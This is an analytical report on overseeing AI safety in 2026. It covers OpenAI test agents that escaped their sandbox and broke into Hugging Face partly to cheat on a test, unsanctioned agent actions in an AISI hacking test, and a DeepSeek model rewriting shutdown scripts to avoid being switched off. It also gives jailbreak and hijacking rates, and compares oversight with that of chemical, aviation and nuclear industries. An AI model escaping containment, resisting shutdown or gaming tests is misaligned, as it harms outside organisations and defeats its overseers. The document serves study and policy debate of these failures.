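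AISI caught a failure that it had helped to cause. On 28 July 2026, its staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a hacking test and began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken the 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI stopped the tests and published an account on 4 August.

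AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute's staff test models under permissive conditions to learn what the models can do. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. According to Out-Law, they also hadn't explicitly told the agents what not to do online. Such conditions may be necessary to measure a dangerous ability, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the severity of the agents' behaviour surprised the institute. Government testers can evidently lose control of a test too, so a law that gives them more models to test should also set rules for containing those models.

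### Complaints, bans and a voting test

People without specialist knowledge can find some AI failures. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. People in the pictures complained, and journalists and campaigners took up the story. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

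The regulators responded to a failure that anyone on X could see. Their powers probably sped up the fix, because X introduced its tighter restrictions only after two countries had blocked the product. But X had started limiting the feature before then, so public anger alone may have produced some of the change.

A wrong answer about voting is harder to notice, because someone who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline usually doesn't know the correct date. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions like this before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 14 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The figure was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

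Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website ordinary users see. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The testers found these errors using a list of questions with known answers, without needing the models' weights or official powers. Such a list is easier to write for voting rules than for biological weapons.

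Chinese officials can test a public chatbot before launch, but the largest group of failures they have published was caught after launch, in a national campaign against more than 14,000 AI products. Outsiders can't tell how much the pre-launch tests catch, because they can't count the chatbots that officials sent back for changes.

### Warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example of how a company handles its own warnings. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline, which the table below combines with Hugging Face's account.

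| Date in 2026 | What the companies noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. OpenAI's staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | After another alert, OpenAI's staff find a serious breach of an internal system. They shut the system down, add protections and restart hacking tests |
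| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and removed the intruders, announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

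OpenAI therefore had at least three warnings before the attack. Its staff treated the breach in early July mainly as a security problem. The next day they told the maker of the affected software about the flaw, but OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents communicating with one another. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

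The alert on 19 July came from the agents' separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compared evidence. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have taken longer to suspect them.

OpenAI also had a safeguard that might have helped, an automatic system that reviews what agents do in its commercial products. When the company later ran this system on records from the incident, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason to disable refusals, but a monitor that only watched the agents would not have interfered with the measurement.

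AISI's response later that month looks faster, but AISI was running only 122 attempts at one challenge, whereas OpenAI's tests involved tens of thousands of agents. By 28 July, anyone running a hacking test had also read about Hugging Face and knew what could go wrong.

### Who was told, and when

Hugging Face found the intruders with its own security monitoring, part of which uses language models to pick out serious alerts. It reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access credentials. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when its staff asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they could run on their own computers.

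This supports the argument that defenders need open models of comparable ability. Hugging Face hosts such models, so it has a business interest in that conclusion. It also said, however, that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A developer could also solve the problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version of its model, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack.

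OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

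The company whose systems the agents attacked told the police and the public before the developer, OpenAI, knew it was responsible. Once OpenAI realized this, it disclosed the main facts quickly. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency".

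### The terms of the outside investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour for OpenAI. They first planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

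The researchers had much more access than outsiders normally get to a closed model. But they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from accessing. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them directly. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its work but were not confident that they would have caught one.

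OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues stated that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked. METR took no payment, though the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers also worried that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting anyone in. They acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

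In July METR had called for more ambitious inquiries in which investigators could run the models, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The OpenAI investigation gave the public a detailed account of the agents less than seven weeks after the attack, but by agreement it left out OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

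### California's lawsuit

California is trying to answer those remaining questions in court. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The California Attorney General makes three main accusations:

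- The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring while failing to follow its own policies.
- OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation, answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

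The state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

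OpenAI's timeline gives California good evidence that staff had warnings. An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet in May, so harm to someone outside the company was foreseeable. The evidence about what senior people knew is weaker, since OpenAI says some warnings never reached the right leaders in a form they understood. That might help the company against an accusation of recklessness, but it also suggests that its system for handling warnings was poor.

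California and OpenAI also give different accounts of how the attack was discovered. California says OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its first announcement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. The later timeline partly supports both accounts, because OpenAI's alert exposed the agents, but Hugging Face's evidence helped show whom they had attacked.

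Other developers have had similar failures, so a complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it doesn't answer the accusation that OpenAI misled the public. A court can order the company to produce internal records and its staff to testify under oath. The lawsuit is therefore a form of state review, though a slow one that began four months after the attack and may take years to produce a judgment.

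### Failures missing from the count

California also disclosed that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state did not say how severe each episode was, and many may have been minor, but the public had heard of only a few. In September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to an attack the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

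METR, an outside research group, had found many more failures before the Hugging Face attack. In May 2026 it published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had voluntarily shared them along with confidential information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of which involved escaping from test environments. Because of these findings, the attack two months later was not a complete surprise, but they did not prevent it.

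When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed escapes of this kind. Meta disclosed one later. A developer that has announced none may have had none, failed to notice them or kept quiet. Ranking companies' safety by their public failures would favour those that watch their agents badly or hide what they find.

The public record also omits failures that someone prevented, which biases it against reviewers who work before release. Suppose a developer's models have 50 dangerous faults. The developer fixes 40 before release without telling anyone, and outsiders find 5 of the other 10 afterwards. The record would show 5 catches by outsiders and none by the developer, although the developer caught 80 percent of the faults and the outsiders caught half of those that remained.

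## What studies of other industries found

In some older industries, researchers can measure harm whether or not a reviewer caught it. For example, American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987, so researchers can compare companies that joined a safety programme with those that didn't. Studies of the chemical industry, pollution audits and medical devices have tested several claims that people make about AI. Aviation and nuclear power also offer well-documented cases.

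### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

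Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 practices, but the codes set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether members reduced their emissions faster than other companies. They used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and branch of the industry.

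Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse. They are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison with non-members, a member could have credited the programme with the whole improvement.

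Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems that can undermine a self-regulation programme. The first is free riding, which the earlier example of two AI firms illustrated. The second is adverse selection, in which poor performers join because membership makes them look better. The third is moral hazard, in which members are tempted to make less effort once membership has reduced outside pressure.

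The study's main weakness is that companies reported their own emissions. If members reported more carefully, they would have looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also measured only toxic emissions, so they could have missed progress in preventing accidents or transporting chemicals safely.

The industry replied in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) that it had since replaced the codes and added a security programme with outside verification. King's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The original findings therefore don't show how well the later version worked.

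AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the early codes, since each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them.

### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when a promise to self-regulate changes what a company does. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had used a government policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

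Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. One possible explanation is that regular inspections make it risky to break a promise, while a company that signs up to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

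Companies chose whether to make the promise, and regulators chose whom to watch, so some other difference between the facilities might explain part of the result. If the result holds for AI, though, the American approach of 2026 has a weakness. Companies accepted voluntary testing after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw two models, and in the study, facilities under that kind of threat followed through less.

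Customers can help enforce voluntary standards. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found that how fully certified companies in China complied with International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards depended partly on whether their customers cared about compliance, checked for it and seemed likely to punish violations. A bank that buys an AI model could check its supplier in the same way, but it has less reason to look for dangers that would mainly affect other people.

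### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about auditors comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year and measured emissions. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

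These safeguards had not worked well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make the auditors honest. The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years.

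| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit on average |
| Who checked the auditor? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 percent of the readings |
| What did accuracy earn? | Nothing extra | Up to 17,500 rupees more per audit in the second year |

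The reform worked through a chain of incentives:

1. A plant could no longer hire a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. The auditor received the same fee whatever the report said, and the fee covered the cost of real measurements.
3. Staff from an engineering college might arrive unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutants at the same place.
4. From the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned the most.
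5. Plants could expect the regulator to receive more accurate reports, so heavy polluters had more reason to fear a penalty.

Under the usual system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The problem was worse for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, but rechecks found that only 41 percent did. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the reform, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

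Pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, so measuring only compliance would have missed most of the benefit. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It did use these penalties, and about 10 percent of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study.

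The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of the most extreme readings. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the new rules.

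### Medical devices and the price of delay

Manufacturers often brought new medical devices to market in Europe before they did so in the United States. In Europe, a private organisation that the manufacturer chose and paid could certify that a device was safe and worked as intended. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally wanted more evidence that a high-risk device helped patients.

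Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, examined whether medical devices approved first in Europe had more safety problems than those approved first in the United States. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 27 percent had an alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

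This comparison was observational. Manufacturers chose where to apply first and may have taken their riskier devices to Europe. An alert also shows only that someone noticed a problem, not how many patients it injured. The result is consistent with stricter review catching more faults, but some of the gap may have other causes.

The stricter American system was also much slower. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined ten heart and blood-vessel treatments that used 27 devices newly approved in Europe. American approval came three to seven years after European approval, and only seven of the 27 devices had received it by the time of the study.

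An invented example shows how to weigh the delay against the safety gain. Two countries each consider 100 devices, and each device would treat 1,000 patients a year. The fast country approves them four years earlier and ends up with 27 faulty devices, while the slow country ends up with 14. A faulty device seriously injures 5 percent of its patients, and doctors stop using it after four years, so the 13 extra faulty devices injure 2,600 people. But in the same four years, the fast country's 73 sound devices treat 292,000 patients who would have waited in the slow country. If the devices spare more than about 9 in every 1,000 of these patients a similar injury, the fast country does better.

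Patients may not get a device as soon as regulators approve it. Hwang said in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* that European doctors seemed to be waiting for the results of American trials before recommending new devices. If so, early approval benefited Europeans less than the approval dates suggest, and exposed fewer of them to faulty devices.

Europe's system also left outsiders with little information. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes a British study in which researchers asked manufacturers which organisation had approved each of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices, and on what clinical evidence. Only four manufacturers gave them the data.

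US review of medical devices also has gaps. *From Registry to Reality* (2025) explains that many devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an older one, and that even under the strictest procedure only a minority of manufacturers must run randomised, blinded trials. The European Union's AI code has a similar exemption from outside evaluation. This saves time, but small differences between successive models can add up to a model very unlike any that outsiders have tested.

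### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. Boeing selected and paid the employees who approved parts of its designs on the agency's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

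The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete system in its certification documents, and that the agency knew too little about it to judge it properly. In 2020 the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, and the company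 didn't tell the FAA about the simulator result. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

The FAA had the power to refuse certification, but it lacked the information to use that power well. Just over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who could act for the agency. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. More staff might have caught the deception, though the FAA also made a poor decision when it had better information. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

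The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how delegated certification can fail when a design changes late and the company controls what the regulator is told. AI reviewers face the same danger, because a developer can add tools or change safeguards after an evaluator has studied a model. But the crashes are a single case that became famous because review failed, and they don't show that delegation is generally worse than direct review. Flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated certification.

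### INPO and the regulator behind it

The operators of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, which puts pressure on those whose plants do badly.

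In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The title refers to the plant operators, because another serious accident at any one plant could have turned the public against them all. INPO is therefore a better example for supporters of industry review than the early Responsible Care programme.

But INPO worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants and can shut them down. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator who ignored INPO could therefore face a much more powerful regulator.

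Insurance gave the operators another reason to listen. They jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all operators to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage to the public than that plant's insurance covers. The maximum contribution is roughly $158 million per reactor, so a careless operator can cost its competitors money as well as damage their reputation.

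It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every US operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC introduced many new rules after Three Mile Island. Inspections by INPO and the NRC also missed some serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressurised water.

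Competition is another reason for caution in applying the example to AI. When INPO began, most nuclear operators were utilities with regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy object that AI has far more uses, develops faster and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that these differences can be informative too, because they help explain why a policy that worked for nuclear power might fail for AI.

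Trout suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which a few leading developers would jointly own an insurer that covers only catastrophic risks. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that such an insurer probably wouldn't form unless the law required developers to buy this cover. Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. The arrangement reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and prices more than offset this.

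### Whether the same conditions could hold for AI

According to King's article for the Tuck School of Business, effective voluntary programmes tend to have someone outside the industry who can put pressure on members, an impartial party that checks compliance, and a way for members to revise the rules. The Gujarat experiment and the INPO case broadly support the need for outside pressure and credible checks. Both also depended on having something fairly definite to inspect.

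**Independence.** In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plants they audited. But the researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents took no payment and still worried about losing access, so a central fund for auditors' fees would not be enough for AI. A regulator would also have to guarantee access, so that a developer couldn't exclude an auditor over an unwelcome report.

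Random rechecks work less well when an auditor has few clients. If each reading had a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, a Gujarat auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten plants would have had an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked. At the same rate, an AI auditor who falsified one result for each of two developers would have only a 36 percent chance. To raise that to 89 percent, the regulator would have to recheck about two thirds of the results. That may be affordable while there are only a few frontier developers, but it would require a second group of qualified testers.

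A penalty can influence companies even if regulators seldom use it. The NRC rarely had to close a plant because of INPO's findings, but operators knew that it could. The European Union's AI regulators can make a comparable threat, but California's fines are too small to have the same effect. The Boeing case shows that even a severe sanction is of little use if the company can hide what the regulator needs to know.

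**Measurable outcomes** are the hardest condition for AI to meet. The engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and standard procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between the two groups' readings suggested a false report. But two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model if one is better at bringing out its abilities. Paying AI auditors to agree with a second team might therefore encourage both to run the same easy tests.

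A regulator could begin with claims that take less judgment to check. A second tester can check whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether its logs are complete and how long staff took to respond to an alert. These checks would not show whether a model is safe, but they would catch a company that reported tests it never ran, like an auditor who reports readings without taking any measurements.

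Developers would release many generations of AI models during a delay of three to seven years like the one for the heart devices. Even in Gujarat, half of the rechecks at reformed plants took place more than 10 days after the audit, and a developer can change a model in that time. Developers could keep an unchanged copy of every audited version, including its safeguards and tools, so a second tester could repeat the audit weeks later. This would show whether the first audit was accurate, but customers might already be using a newer version that needs its own tests.

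## Why national safety records are hard to compare

AI companies in China, the United States and Europe have no common form for reporting failures, unlike American chemical plants, which all report their emissions in the same way. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a series of tests by CAISI, which has measured Chinese models against American ones since 2025.

### What CAISI found

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three models from DeepSeek and four from American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.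 In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords.

The results for a newer Chinese model were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), the testers used the strongest of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in each scenario, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. It seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The biology test scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that gave detailed but useless instructions would have scored as badly as one that gave working ones.

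CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated in August) mainly measured hacking skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, but the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results can't show which safeguards work better. If safety is judged by how much damage a model could do, Kimi K3 would rank as safer than the American models.

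DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all work under Chinese law, so national law can't explain why their models differ a good deal. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research, a safety testing lab in Singapore, found that a three-year-old public jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

### Downloaded weights and finished services

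CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models it tested in July and ran them on its own servers, without adding any filters. It used the American models through their developers' online services and left the developers' filters on for the tests of safeguards and hijacking. CAISI warned that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially in those tests. It had also run DeepSeek's weights itself in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

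CAISI's approach is a sensible way to find out what a business or a criminal gets by downloading a Chinese model. But Chinese officials review finished public services, mainly for their content, so CAISI's results are weak evidence of how well that review works.

A model's weights and the service built on them can differ greatly in safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, tested the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails, the extra protections that a provider puts around a model (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). To avoid being switched off, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Guardrails also raised its safety scores under attack by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Two honest testers could therefore publish very different safety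 records for the same model, under the same law, if only one of them tested it with guardrails.

DeepSeek now treats the online version of a model and its released weights as separate products. Under a policy it published on 3 December, a model needs one approval for online use and another before the company releases its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

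Still, CAISI's choice to run the weights itself is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro through the company's official API, the connection that software developers use. The model blocked every harmful request they made directly, but their jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. They didn't report testing an American model with the same attacks, so the study shows a serious weakness but doesn't measure a national gap. DeepSeek's API may also have fewer filters than its public chatbot.

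### Openness, budget, capability and law

Even identical test conditions would not separate the effect of national law from confounding factors. The Chinese models in CAISI's tests differ from most of the American ones in several ways, any of which could affect safety.

The most obvious difference is that the Chinese models had open weights, while nearly all the American ones were closed. The companies' budgets differ too. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. If Z.ai were in California and had no richer affiliates, it would fall well below the $500 million threshold for most of SB 53's duties. A company of that size might spend little on safeguards under either country's law.

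Chinese models have also tended to be less capable. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. A weaker model may be easier to trick but less useful to the person who tricks it, so the gap could raise or lower the risk. Comparing Chinese and American models of similar ability would help, but testers first have to agree on how capable each model is. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance, which makes its estimate more trustworthy than one from a developer that can choose its best results.

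Smaller choices in testing, such as the language used, also affect results. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, the model agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English. A tester who used only English would have missed most of the effect. Repeating a test can also change a score. GLM-5.2 scored about 21 percent on a benchmark of hacking skill in CAISI's July report and 24 percent on the same benchmark in the later Kimi K3 assessment. Many of the gaps between competing models are similarly small.

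### Testers with an interest in the result

CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and officials have presented its work as part of that competition. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the 2025 report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American dominance. The Trump administration's AI plan instructs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for security flaws and foreign influence. These instructions give CAISI more reason to publish the faults of Chinese models than those of American models, which it tests by agreement with the companies that make them.

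CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese companies. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well and that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It describes its test conditions in enough detail for readers to see the mismatch between weights and services. It reproduced some of the developers' results to check that it had set up the Chinese models correctly.

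Other testers have interests too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. They published these results on the website of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Concordia AI had the opposite incentive, because DeepSeek commissioned and paid for its assessment. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings, but a tester may still hope for more work from the same client.

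The agreement between these testers is more persuasive than any one of their findings. Concordia AI found that attacks designed around DeepSeek V4 Pro's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found better controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, but that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down. American officials did not invent the weaknesses in DeepSeek's safeguards, but these findings don't show that Chinese law caused them or that American law would have prevented them.

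### How a failure gets into a database

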